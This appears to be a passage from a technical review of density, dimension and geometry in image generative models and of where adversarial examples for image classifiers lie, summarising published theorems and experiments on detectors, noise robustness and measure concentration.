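α + D/(L·√(2π)) · e^(−z²/2) ≤ 1

where z is the value below which a standard bell curve has probability α/2. For D/L = 0.5, at least 19% of the images are bad. For D/L = 0.01, the minimum is only about 0.4%. A generator can therefore keep bad images rare by changing very steeply between the pieces. With many equal pieces and a fixed maximum steepness, the bound gets worse, and the share of good images tends to zero as the number of pieces grows. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) had already described the trade-off between covering all the pieces and producing few images outside them, and Tanielian and colleagues put numbers on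 it.

Tanielian and colleagues then looked for these bad images by ranking the output of trained generators by steepness. On MNIST, the steepest examples included shapes halfway between a 0 and a 6, and on Fashion-MNIST they included shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the steepest 20% raised precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, from 91.2% to 93.3% on MNIST and from 86.3% to 89.8% on Fashion-MNIST, but the remaining images covered slightly less of the real data.

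The theorem assumes that the data lie in separate pieces. Tanielian and colleagues think this is likely for symbols that people designed to look distinct, such as digits, and for ImageNet classes whose objects appear in many different settings. The experiments are consistent with that assumption, but a generator would also need to be steep where real images are rare but not absent, to avoid producing too many of them.

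The generator studies are compatible with the path through grey, because the studies concern probability and the path concerns density. A generator learns to produce images as often as they occur, so it should rarely produce plain grey squares, however high the density there. Generators' difficulties between classes are evidence that little probability lies there, but they don't show that every path between the classes crosses a region of low density.

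### How noise merges separate peaks

Even if clean images form isolated dense regions, adding enough noise joins them. If two equal Gaussian peaks have standard deviation s and centres a distance D apart, noise of variance t widens each peak to a standard deviation of √(s² + t). The dip between them disappears once this standard deviation reaches D/2.

Merging density peaks centred on different whole pictures takes very strong noise. Two pictures of 4,096 pixels that typically differ by 0.25 per pixel are 0.25 × √4,096 = 16 apart. Two very narrow peaks centred on them would merge when the noise had a standard deviation of 8 per pixel, eight times the range from black to white. Guth and colleagues include noise this strong in training. Noise on the scale of an adversarial attack, with a standard deviation of 8/255, would merge only peaks less than about 0.06 apart.

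Because the peaks merge as noise is added, the combined distribution over pictures and noise levels is connected whether or not the distribution of clean pictures is. This allows dual score matching to compare the densities of separate peaks. Diffusion models learn from pictures at all these noise levels, so their success is not evidence for or against isolated dense regions among clean pictures.

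### High density with almost no images

The grey square is an extreme case of a place with high density and few images, but much less extreme cases are possible because volume depends strongly on width. Suppose two groups of pictures have equal probability and are spread evenly over two regions of the same shape in 4,096 dimensions, one of them 1% wider than the other in every direction. The wider region has 1.01^4096, or about 5 × 10^17, times the volume, so the narrower one is that many times denser. The difference is only 0.04 dB/dim.

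If the narrower region held just one billionth of the total probability, a sample of 50,000 photographs would almost certainly contain none from it, but the region would still be about 500 million times as dense as the wider one. If it were half as wide as the other region, instead of 1% narrower, it could hold as little as 10^−1,200 of the probability and still be denser.

Guth and colleagues express the general rule as

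log p = log f − d · log r

where f is the region's share of the probability, r is its width, and a constant that depends on its shape is left out. The width counts d times and the share only once.

Trained models assign high densities to pictures they never generate. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, credit Choi and colleagues (2018) and Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) with discovering this. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs often gives higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to other CIFAR-10 photographs. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST does the same with MNIST digits. Kamkari and colleagues reproduced this in diffusion models and in normalising flows, generators built so that one can calculate the density of any image. One flow trained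 on Fashion-MNIST gave lower densities to its own output than to digits.

The effect runs in one direction. It appears when the foreign pictures are simpler than the training pictures, and Kamkari and colleagues explain this by local dimension. Their example has two Gaussians in three dimensions, far apart from each other. The first is shaped like a pancake, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The second is shaped like a needle, with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two. The pancake stands for the training data and the needle for the simpler foreign data. If the needle holds a small share δ of the probability, the ratio of its peak density to the pancake's is about

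δ · σ/ε

so the needle is denser whenever ε is less than δσ. With a share of one in a million and a thickness of one billionth of its length, the needle is a thousand times as dense as the pancake. Almost every sample still comes from the pancake.

Each additional direction in which the foreign data are thin multiplies the density ratio by σ/ε. With 1,000 such directions and a σ/ε of only 10, the ratio grows by a factor of 10^1000. If the foreign data were spread out in more directions than the training data, high density over a large volume would give them a large probability. The model would then generate these images often, which would conflict with its training.

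Leung and colleagues prove that as a ball around an image shrinks to nothing, the slope of the logarithm of its probability against the logarithm of its radius tends to the local dimension. Doubling the radius of a very small ball therefore multiplies its probability by about 4 where the data are two-dimensional, and by about 2^1000 where they have 1,000 dimensions. Density alone is thus a poor measure of how many images there are around a point. To detect foreign images, Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image as familiar only if its density and local dimension are both high.

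Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. Their method removes noise from static in the usual way until it reaches a chosen noise level, then follows a path without randomness that leads to denser images. On CIFAR-10, the image at the end of this path was denser than all 512 ordinary samples from the same starting point, at every noise level they tried.

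The images found in this way look little like photographs. Switching to the new path at a high noise level gives nearly blank pictures, switching at a moderate level gives something like a cartoon, and switching late gives a blurred photograph. None of the training sets contained cartoons. For ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, ordinary samples average 3.16 bits per dimension and the densest group averages −2.74, a difference of about 18 dB/dim. For FFHQ, the averages are 1.01 and −4.01, a difference of about 15 dB/dim.

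Karczewski and colleagues attribute this to local dimension too, since cartoons and blurred pictures have little fine detail that could vary. As evidence, they report a 97% correlation between density and information content, measured by compressed file size. They used 1,344 images, consisting of 192 faces at seven levels of blur, including none. Strong blurring both shrinks the file and raises the density, so the correlation could be much weaker among unblurred photographs.

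### Real peaks or artefacts of the model

Kamkari and colleagues treat the peaks at foreign images as errors, assuming that a distribution with no house numbers has a true density of practically zero at a house number. Training does little to remove such an error. Total probability must be 1, so a false peak takes probability away from the real data, but only as much as its density times its volume. If that product is 10^−1,000, the peak has no measurable effect on how well the model fits the real data.

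Local dimension explains how a false peak can hold so little probability, but not why models place peaks at images of house numbers. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite 2020 studies of normalising flows by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues. Those studies found that the networks mostly learn local detail and the correlations between neighbouring pixels, which very different kinds of picture share. Kamkari and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that other models behave similarly.

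The heights of the most extreme peaks can't be taken literally, because they exceed the limit for stored 8-bit pictures, which is 24.1 dB/dim, or 0 bits per dimension. Karczewski and colleagues' densest ImageNet and FFHQ images are above this limit, with negative bits per dimension. In their CIFAR-10 models, the densest groups average 0.24 and 0.46 bits per dimension, which is just below the limit but still nearly 12 dB/dim above ordinary samples.

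A density peak may still be correct even if the image there is unlike any in the dataset. The densest point of a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is also unlike any of its samples, and a blurred face may really have a higher density than a sharp one. Among real photographs, the evidence that simpler images generally have higher density is strong, because the pattern appears within the data and both models that Guth and colleagues trained on separate images showed it. The density of a cartoon in a model of faces can't be checked this way. If the surrounding region has a probability of 10^−1,000, no dataset will ever contain a sample from it, so its estimated density depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

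The grey square in the middle of the contrast paths has the same problem. Its estimated density of 47.5 dB/dim is far above the limit of 24.1, so it can't be the average density over the cube that the stored picture represents. But the path only requires the grey square to be denser than the photographs, which it could be even with a very small probability. If the chance of drawing exactly this grey square were 10^−1,000, its average density would still be about 21.6 dB/dim, higher than that of roughly 98% of photographs on the fitted Gumbel curve.

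## Where adversarial inputs lie relative to the data

### Pockets like the rational numbers

Adversarial examples are another kind of image that datasets almost never contain, although nearly every photograph has one very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they may be extremely improbable yet present everywhere, like the rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers) among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Mathematicians call such a set "dense", a term unrelated to probability density.

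Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a toy classifier of this kind. It tells positive from negative numbers correctly unless the number is rational. It makes no errors on randomly drawn test numbers, but each of those numbers has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it. They ask why training would give a deep network such a strange rule, which the pocket hypothesis does not explain.

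The analogy can't be literally true of ordinary networks. A network's scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong label has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score in some small ball around that point. Every such error pocket therefore has some volume, though how much is an open question.

### Broad regions instead of pockets

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) rejected the comparison with rational numbers, although Goodfellow and Szegedy had also worked on the original paper. It argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

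A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of d pixel values by ε, always in the direction that pushes the sum towards the wrong label. The sum then changes by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by only about ε·m·√d if the weights are similar in size. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the attacker's shifts therefore change the sum about 55 times as much as random ones.

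If this is right, any sufficiently long step that partly follows the attacker's direction should fool the network, wherever exactly it ends. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image of a handwritten 4 along such a direction and recording the network's scores at each step. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step lengths, as expected if adversarial inputs occupy a broad region rather than a small pocket.

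Broad regions also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since tiny, unrelated pockets in two networks would rarely overlap. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% in a second network, while larger random noise caused no errors. Different models also tend to make the same errors. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified one of Goodfellow and colleagues' examples, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

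In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the adversarial examples that transfer between two networks for handwritten digits form a 25-dimensional space within the 784-dimensional image space. They also built a variant of the digit dataset on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so transfer isn't inevitable. According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), an attacker can use a subspace only if it includes a non-negligible part of the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest.

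*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) disputes that linearity is the cause of adversarial examples. It argues that linear classifiers do not always suffer from them, and that the adversarial examples affecting deep networks should differ from those affecting linear classifiers. Even if linearity is not the cause, the error regions could be broad for some other reason.

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) used random noise to probe the regions where these images lie. They tested a linear classifier and a deep network on digits, and a deep network on ImageNet. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with the smallest distortions they could find, added noise of varying strength 100 times per image, and recorded the labels. Moving the images completely out of the adversarial regions took noise with a much higher variance than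 the original distortion. If the regions were very thin pockets, far weaker noise would have changed the labels.

The labels of the original photographs were even more stable. This difference could arise without any special structure around the adversarial images. An attack that looks for the smallest distortion stops just past the boundary, while the original photograph lies farther from the boundary, on the other side.

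### What a flat boundary predicts

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the rarity of errors under random noise doesn't support the pocket hypothesis, because a completely flat boundary would also make such errors rare.

Suppose that a flat boundary passes at distance D from an image, and that everything beyond it gets a wrong label. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value pushes the image in a random direction, but only the part of the push at right angles to the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The error rate under noise is therefore

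μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. Random changes about 24 times as long as the shortest harmful one therefore leave the classification correct 99% of the time, even without any pockets of errors. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of only about 0.17, so this contrast comes from the high dimension of the images.

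Lower error rates don't move the boundary much farther away. If noise of the same strength caused one error in a billion, a flat boundary would still be only 0.60 from the image. For it to be more than 1.74 away, the greatest distance that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows, the error rate would have to be below about 10^−67, which is too low for any test with random noise to confirm.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the nearest error was close to the formula's prediction for most images. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries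 farther from the images than predicted.

Ford and colleagues also compared the five networks with a theorem about noisy copies of an image, which holds for error regions of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum. Scattering the same errors across many small pockets would put most copies closer to an error. In all five networks, the measured distances were close to the maximum, which suggests that most errors belong to large, compact regions. However, the search followed the gradient and may have missed very small pockets.

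One ImageNet picture of a panda shows how the formula could fail. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack found a poodle error fairly close to that, at 0.189. But another attack, not limited to one label, found an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) only 0.024 away. If the boundary there were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". If the true share is much lower, the indri region must be narrow near the panda.

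### Stable to random changes but not to chosen ones

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around the image. If a flat boundary passes at distance D, the chance of crossing it is at most

½ · (1 − D²/R²)^(d/2)

which shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions d grows. When the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary and d = 3,072, the chance is at most about one in ten million.

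They also give a simple model of data in which a classifier is accurate and yet nearly every input is vulnerable. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 0.1 apart. Although the centres are so close, a flat boundary halfway between them separates the classes well, because in high dimensions nearly all the points in a ball are close to the plane through its centre that is parallel to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, with points spread evenly through the balls, their formulas give an accuracy of at least 98.9%. A change of length 0.1 can make the classifier get at least 98.9% of the points wrong, but a random change of up to that length leaves at most about 4% misclassified.

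To test real networks, Sutton and colleagues attacked each image and then tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the successful attack. The first three rows of the table give medians across networks that each distinguish two classes. The last three columns give the share of attackable test images for which at least one random change caused an error.

| Dataset | Attack succeeds | Random, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
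|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Random changes are much less effective than chosen ones, as the theory predicts, but the numbers don't fit a single flat boundary. With such a boundary, 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long as the attack's should find an error for at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they found one for 40.6%. For Fashion-MNIST, which has only 784 dimensions, they should find one for more than 99% of the images, but found one for only 57.4%.

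The CIFAR-10 result probably means that the boundary is often closer than the attack found. The attack searched along only one direction per image, so its distance is an upper limit. The boundary may instead curve around the image, so that more directions lead to errors. The shortfall on Fashion-MNIST suggests that the error regions near some images are narrower than a flat boundary would make them. Neither result requires errors to be finely scattered through the space, but the boundary is only roughly flat.

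An error can exist near an image even if a given procedure doesn't find it, so a failed random search is only weak evidence that the image is safe. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) builds a general theory that treats the nearby errors and the paths by which an attack reaches them as different objects.

The difference between random and chosen changes also affects training. Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.25, gave an ordinary digit network an error rate of 89.4%. Adding random noise of the same maximum size during training left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with noise on CIFAR-10 helped little, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues, however,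 reported that training with Gaussian noise moved the boundary farther from the average image, though less than adversarial training did.

### Whether adversarial inputs have low density

Error regions can be broad and still lie where images are rare. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in low-density regions, where classifiers have seen almost no training examples. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. This model gives each pixel value a probability based on the pixels before it, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole image.

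Their test ranks a new image by likelihood among the N training images. The p-value is

p = (T + 1)/(N + 1)

where T is the number of training images that are no more likely than the new one. Ordinary images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of unaltered test images nearly did. Attacked images, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, had systematically lower likelihoods and p-values. The shift was clearest for attacks that made larger changes, but it also appeared for two attacks designed to find very small ones.

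Random changes of up to eight steps also lowered the likelihood, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92% on unaltered images to 87% on the randomly changed ones. Under the same limit on the size of the changes, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 15%, and an iterative attack reduced it to 0%. Low density alone therefore can't explain the errors. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that many neural networks share.

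In the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, with 3,072 dimensions and evenly filled balls, moving a point straight to the boundary takes it outside both balls, where the data density is zero, about 95% of the time. A random change of length 0.05, the typical distance to the boundary, also takes a point outside both balls more than 80% of the time, but it almost never changes the label. Leaving the data is therefore a side effect of most changes of this size, and only a few directions lead to the boundary.

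Ranking is also a limited measure of where an image lies. Song and colleagues describe the likelihoods as typically several orders of magnitude lower, but density must fall by a far larger factor to lower an image's rank noticeably. If CIFAR-10 photographs vary in density about as much as the ImageNet pictures of Guth and colleagues, one standard deviation is 4.1 dB/dim, or a factor of about 10^1,260. An attacked photograph with a plain background could lose that much density and still have a higher density than most unaltered photographs. The experiment therefore shows that attacks lower density, but not that every adversarial example has an unusually low density for an image.

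Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured a different kind of density, in the space of values from a network's last hidden layer, just before it chooses a label. They placed a small Gaussian bump at the position of each training image of the predicted class, and scored a new image by the total height of the bumps at its position.

In CIFAR-10, between 70.1% and 98.8% of adversarial examples had a lower score than their originals, depending on the attack. Between 69.6% and 99.1% had a lower score than a copy of the original with an equally large random change. Unlike the PixelCNN likelihood, this score therefore distinguishes adversarial changes from random ones.

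The score compares an image with the class that the network assigns to it, in terms of the features that the network uses to choose labels. It doesn't measure how common the image is overall. If a network labels a picture of a cat "dog", a low score may only mean that the picture is unusual for a dog, even if it is ordinary for a cat. In a small experiment with digits, Feinman and colleagues followed several images through an attack. The score for the original class fell, the score for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

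They combined this score with a measure of the network's uncertainty, which was how much its output varied when they switched off random parts of it. The combined detector ranked a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary or noisy image 92.6% of the time for MNIST, 85.5% for CIFAR-10 and 90.2% for SVHN, compared with 50% for guesswork.

The two measures could disagree sharply. When an attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past the boundary, the density score was lower than for the original image in 98.8% of cases, but the uncertainty was higher in only 4.0%. Judged by uncertainty, most of these adversarial examples were easier for the network to classify than the real photographs.

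The local dimension of the data is another possible signal of adversarial inputs. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) applies it to the regions around adversarial examples, and *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) covers its shortcomings there. Huang, Chen and Chung found that estimates from neighbouring images are sensitive to contrast, which any such test must take into account.

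### Detectors against informed attackers

A detector that catches existing attacks may only be picking up a trait those attacks happen to share. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as normal.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten detectors from seven papers by choosing a suitable attack objective for each. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know of them. According to Song and colleagues, the broken detectors include the one by Feinman and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. The examples that standard attacks find often lie in low-density regions of a network's feature space, but an attacker can find others that do not.

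PixelDefend tries to repair adversarial images as well as detect them. Before passing an image to the classifier, it searches for a more likely one, changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps. A full search would take too long, so it chooses the most likely value for one pixel at a time. Song and colleagues report that this raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack they tried that could change each value by up to eight steps. Moving images back towards higher density thus seemed to undo much of the damage.

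The PixelDefend paper also reported an attack on the purifier and the classifier together, which failed because the gradients vanished on the way through the purifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) presented an attack that worked. It reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9% with a maximum change of 0.031, which is almost exactly eight brightness steps. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

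This result weakens the low-density explanation as well as the defence. The purifier generally raised the likelihood of the attacked images that Song and colleagues tested, though not to the level of unaltered images. Here, it often failed to restore the correct label. If it also raised the likelihood of these images, they remained misclassified at a higher density, though the accuracy figure doesn't show how high.

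Learning the distribution of the images doesn't protect a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model that learns to generate handwritten digits as well as label them. It mislabelled only 0.88% of unaltered digits, but 97.5% of adversarial ones with a perturbation budget of 0.25. They note that another kind of generative training might still help.

### On and off the data manifold

Feinman and colleagues assume that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They reason that an adversarial change doesn't meaningfully change the picture, whereas moving along the manifold can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. But many movements along the manifold don't change the subject. A slightly different camera angle or softer light turns one photograph of a cat into another of the same cat, and a classifier may get the second one wrong.

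Classifiers make errors on the manifold. The network that Song and colleagues attacked mislabels 8% of CIFAR-10 test images, which are unaltered natural images. If such an image lies within the perturbation budget of a correctly labelled photograph of the same object, an attacker can use it as an adversarial example that lies on the manifold. Datasets rarely contain two pictures that close together, so finding such pairs requires a model that can make small, realistic changes to a photograph.

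The distinction between on and off the manifold is clearer for plain photographs than for textured ones. At the scale of typical attacks, a textured picture can change in far more directions and stay on the manifold. A small change to a plain picture will usually move it off the manifold, whether or not an attacker chose the change, while a change of the same size to a picture of gravel may produce another realistic picture of gravel. Attacks on textured pictures should therefore be harder to detect with density tests, even when the classifier's errors are just as serious.

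## Why smooth, spread-out data make adversarial examples unavoidable

According to several theorems, if images are spread smoothly over a space of many dimensions, almost every image lies close to an error, or at least close to a point with a different label. If photographs were spread this way, uneven density would not be needed to explain adversarial examples and might even protect against them.

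### How fast a set of errors grows

The proofs rely on isoperimetric inequalities. According to the oldest one, the ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. A shape with a small surface area gains little volume when a thin layer is added all over it. Isoperimetric inequalities therefore give a minimum for how much a set grows when it expands to include every point within a distance ε.

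For the standard Gaussian, the minimum is known exactly. If a set has probability Φ(a), where Φ(z) is again the share of a bell curve below z, its expansion by ε has a probability of at least

Φ(a + ε)

The set that grows most slowly is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, as in the theorem of Ford and colleagues about noisy images. If a classifier mislabels 1% of samples, then a = −2.33, and at least 99% of samples lie within a distance of 4.65 of an error, whatever shape the errors form.

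These distances are the same in any number of dimensions, but the samples are farther apart when there are more dimensions. In one dimension, 4.65 spans nearly all of the data. In a million dimensions, two typical samples are about 1,400 apart, so a step of 4.65 is tiny by comparison.

### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this effect on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their data points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. The points cover each sphere evenly, and a boundary halfway between the spheres separates the two classes perfectly.

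A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it, moving each point only along its own sphere so that its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer together than 1.25. These adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold, where the data are as dense as anywhere else on the sphere, so neither low density nor leaving the manifold can explain them.

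The slowest-growing set on a sphere is a round cap. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where p is the accuracy. For an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of various sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum. The only way to make these networks much more robust was therefore to reduce their errors.

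The simplest of the three designs shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors near most points. Its boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the coordinates of a point after a rotation. The network is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 α values were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was only about 10^−20. At a typical point on the inner sphere, every squared coordinate is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the α values, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards the axes where α is too high.

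With unlimited training data, the same network got all 500 values right and had no adversarial examples. So on this dataset, errors are avoidable, although high dimension makes even a small number of them dangerous.

### Any space with measure concentration

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the same thing happens wherever there is measure concentration. Their argument doesn't require knowing which shape grows most slowly. Suppose that expanding any set with at least half the probability by a distance b captures more than 99% of all inputs, and that a classifier mislabels 1% of them. If the inputs farther than b from every error had at least half the probability, expanding them by b would capture some of the errors, which is impossible because every error is more than b away. More than half of the inputs must therefore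 lie within b of an error. Expanding this set by another b captures more than 99% of all inputs, so more than 99% of inputs are within 2b of an error.

In many well-known distributions, b is small compared with the data. For example, suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent values, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a classifier mislabels 1% of such inputs, a standard inequality shows that an attacker who can change any 169 of the values (5.5%) can cause an error on at least 99% of inputs. Such inputs look like static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images have measure concentration.

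*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that attacks can also find these errors in polynomial time if the original error rate is not negligible. This means that their running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the input.

Both theorems assume that the classifier gets some inputs wrong, so they do not apply to a perfect classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such results from those that hold for every classifier and depend only on the geometry of the problem.

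### Images spread over the cube

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove a result for every classifier on the cube of possible images, assuming that the density of each class c never exceeds some number U_c. They count an image as vulnerable if the classifier gives some point within a distance ε of it a label other than the image's own class.

At most one label can cover more than half of the cube. For any other class, the points with different labels fill at least half of it. Expanding this set by ε in the L2 norm leaves a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and only images in that remaining volume are safe. Since the density is at most U_c, the probability of being safe is at most U_c times the volume. A random image of the class is therefore misclassified or vulnerable with a probability of at least

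1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The limit on the remaining volume comes from the Gaussian. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian sample gives an even spread over the cube. Φ never rises more steeply than 1/√(2π), or 0.40, so a step of ε in the cube corresponds to a step of at least 2.5ε among the Gaussian samples, where the exact inequality applies. (The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, derive the corrected form from the proof.)

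If ten classes each fill a separate tenth of the cube evenly, then U_c = 10, and in every class but at most one, at least 93% of images are misclassified or vulnerable at ε = 1. At ε = 1.74, the Euclidean length of the largest change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, the figure is above 99.99%. The bound doesn't include the number of dimensions, d, although the cube's diameter grows as √d.

A perfect classifier exists in this example, and when a small change to an image alters the label it gives, the image really has moved into another class. Such an image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person who knew the classes would also relabel it. For the theorem to describe images that fool only machines, people's labels would have to stay the same under small changes. But people's labels also divide up the cube, so the theorem applies to them too. It would apply even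 if people answered "don't know" for most of the cube, because small changes would then make most pictures unrecognisable. If people are robust to small changes, the classes of real images must violate the theorem's assumption.

The result is also much weaker for the L∞ norm, the usual norm in robustness tests. A classifier that checks only whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5 divides the cube in half. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its label only if that pixel is within 8/255 of the threshold, which is true for about 6% of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues find that this weakness is real and not just a gap in their proof.

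An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to change the image only slightly more than one who will accept any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if every label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, the extra distance is at most about 1.5, however many dimensions there are. The proof also assumes that the density has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. In their attacks on trained networks, aiming for a particular label took on average two to four times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack.

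### Putting a measured density into the bound

The densities that Guth and colleagues estimated for photographs make it possible to test the cube theorem. The calculation that follows is our own. Their average for greyscale ImageNet pictures of 4,096 pixels is 11.4 dB/dim. If U_c had this value, its natural logarithm would be about 10,752, and the bound would rise above zero only when

πε² + ln(2πε) > 10,752

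or when ε is more than about 58.5. The diameter of the whole cube is 64. An attacker would have to change the pixels by about 0.91 of the full range from black to white, in root mean square, before the theorem guaranteed a single adversarial example. Once past the threshold, the guarantee jumps from 0% to 99% of images within a further distance of 0.013.

The theorem uses U_c, the highest density in the class, so substituting the average density makes the threshold too small. At 24.1 dB/dim, the limit for stored 8-bit pictures, the threshold would be about 85, which is larger than the cube. Applying the same argument only to the least dense 5% of photographs, those below 6.1 dB/dim, still gives a threshold of about 43.

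For 4,096 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 moves an image a distance of 2.0. The theorem gives a nontrivial bound at that distance only if U_c is below about four million, or 0.016 dB/dim, which would require the data to be spread almost perfectly evenly over the cube. Errors in the density estimates are far too small to close a gap this large.

Photographs may still be vulnerable even though this bound fails. The two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have no volume, so the density on them is infinite and the cube theorem doesn't apply. Yet a network that mislabels even a small share of either sphere has errors near most points on that sphere. High density in pixel space therefore rules out the cube theorem's argument that adversarial examples are inevitable, but not an argument based on measure concentration within the data.

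### Thickened data and enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues anticipate that images might lie on thin surfaces with infinite density. They reply that adding a little uniform noise to every pixel thickens the data, giving them a positive volume and a finite density. The theorem then applies to the thickened data.

The reply makes the bound finite but not necessarily useful. If the noise can move each pixel by up to 8/255 either way, it spreads every picture over a small cube with sides of 16/255. This guarantees only that the density is at most 12.0 dB/dim, which is slightly above the average for photographs even before noise is added. The threshold for ε could still be as high as 60. For the noise alone to guarantee vulnerability at a distance of 2.0, it would have to cover about 99.6% of the range from black to white, which would reduce the pictures to static.

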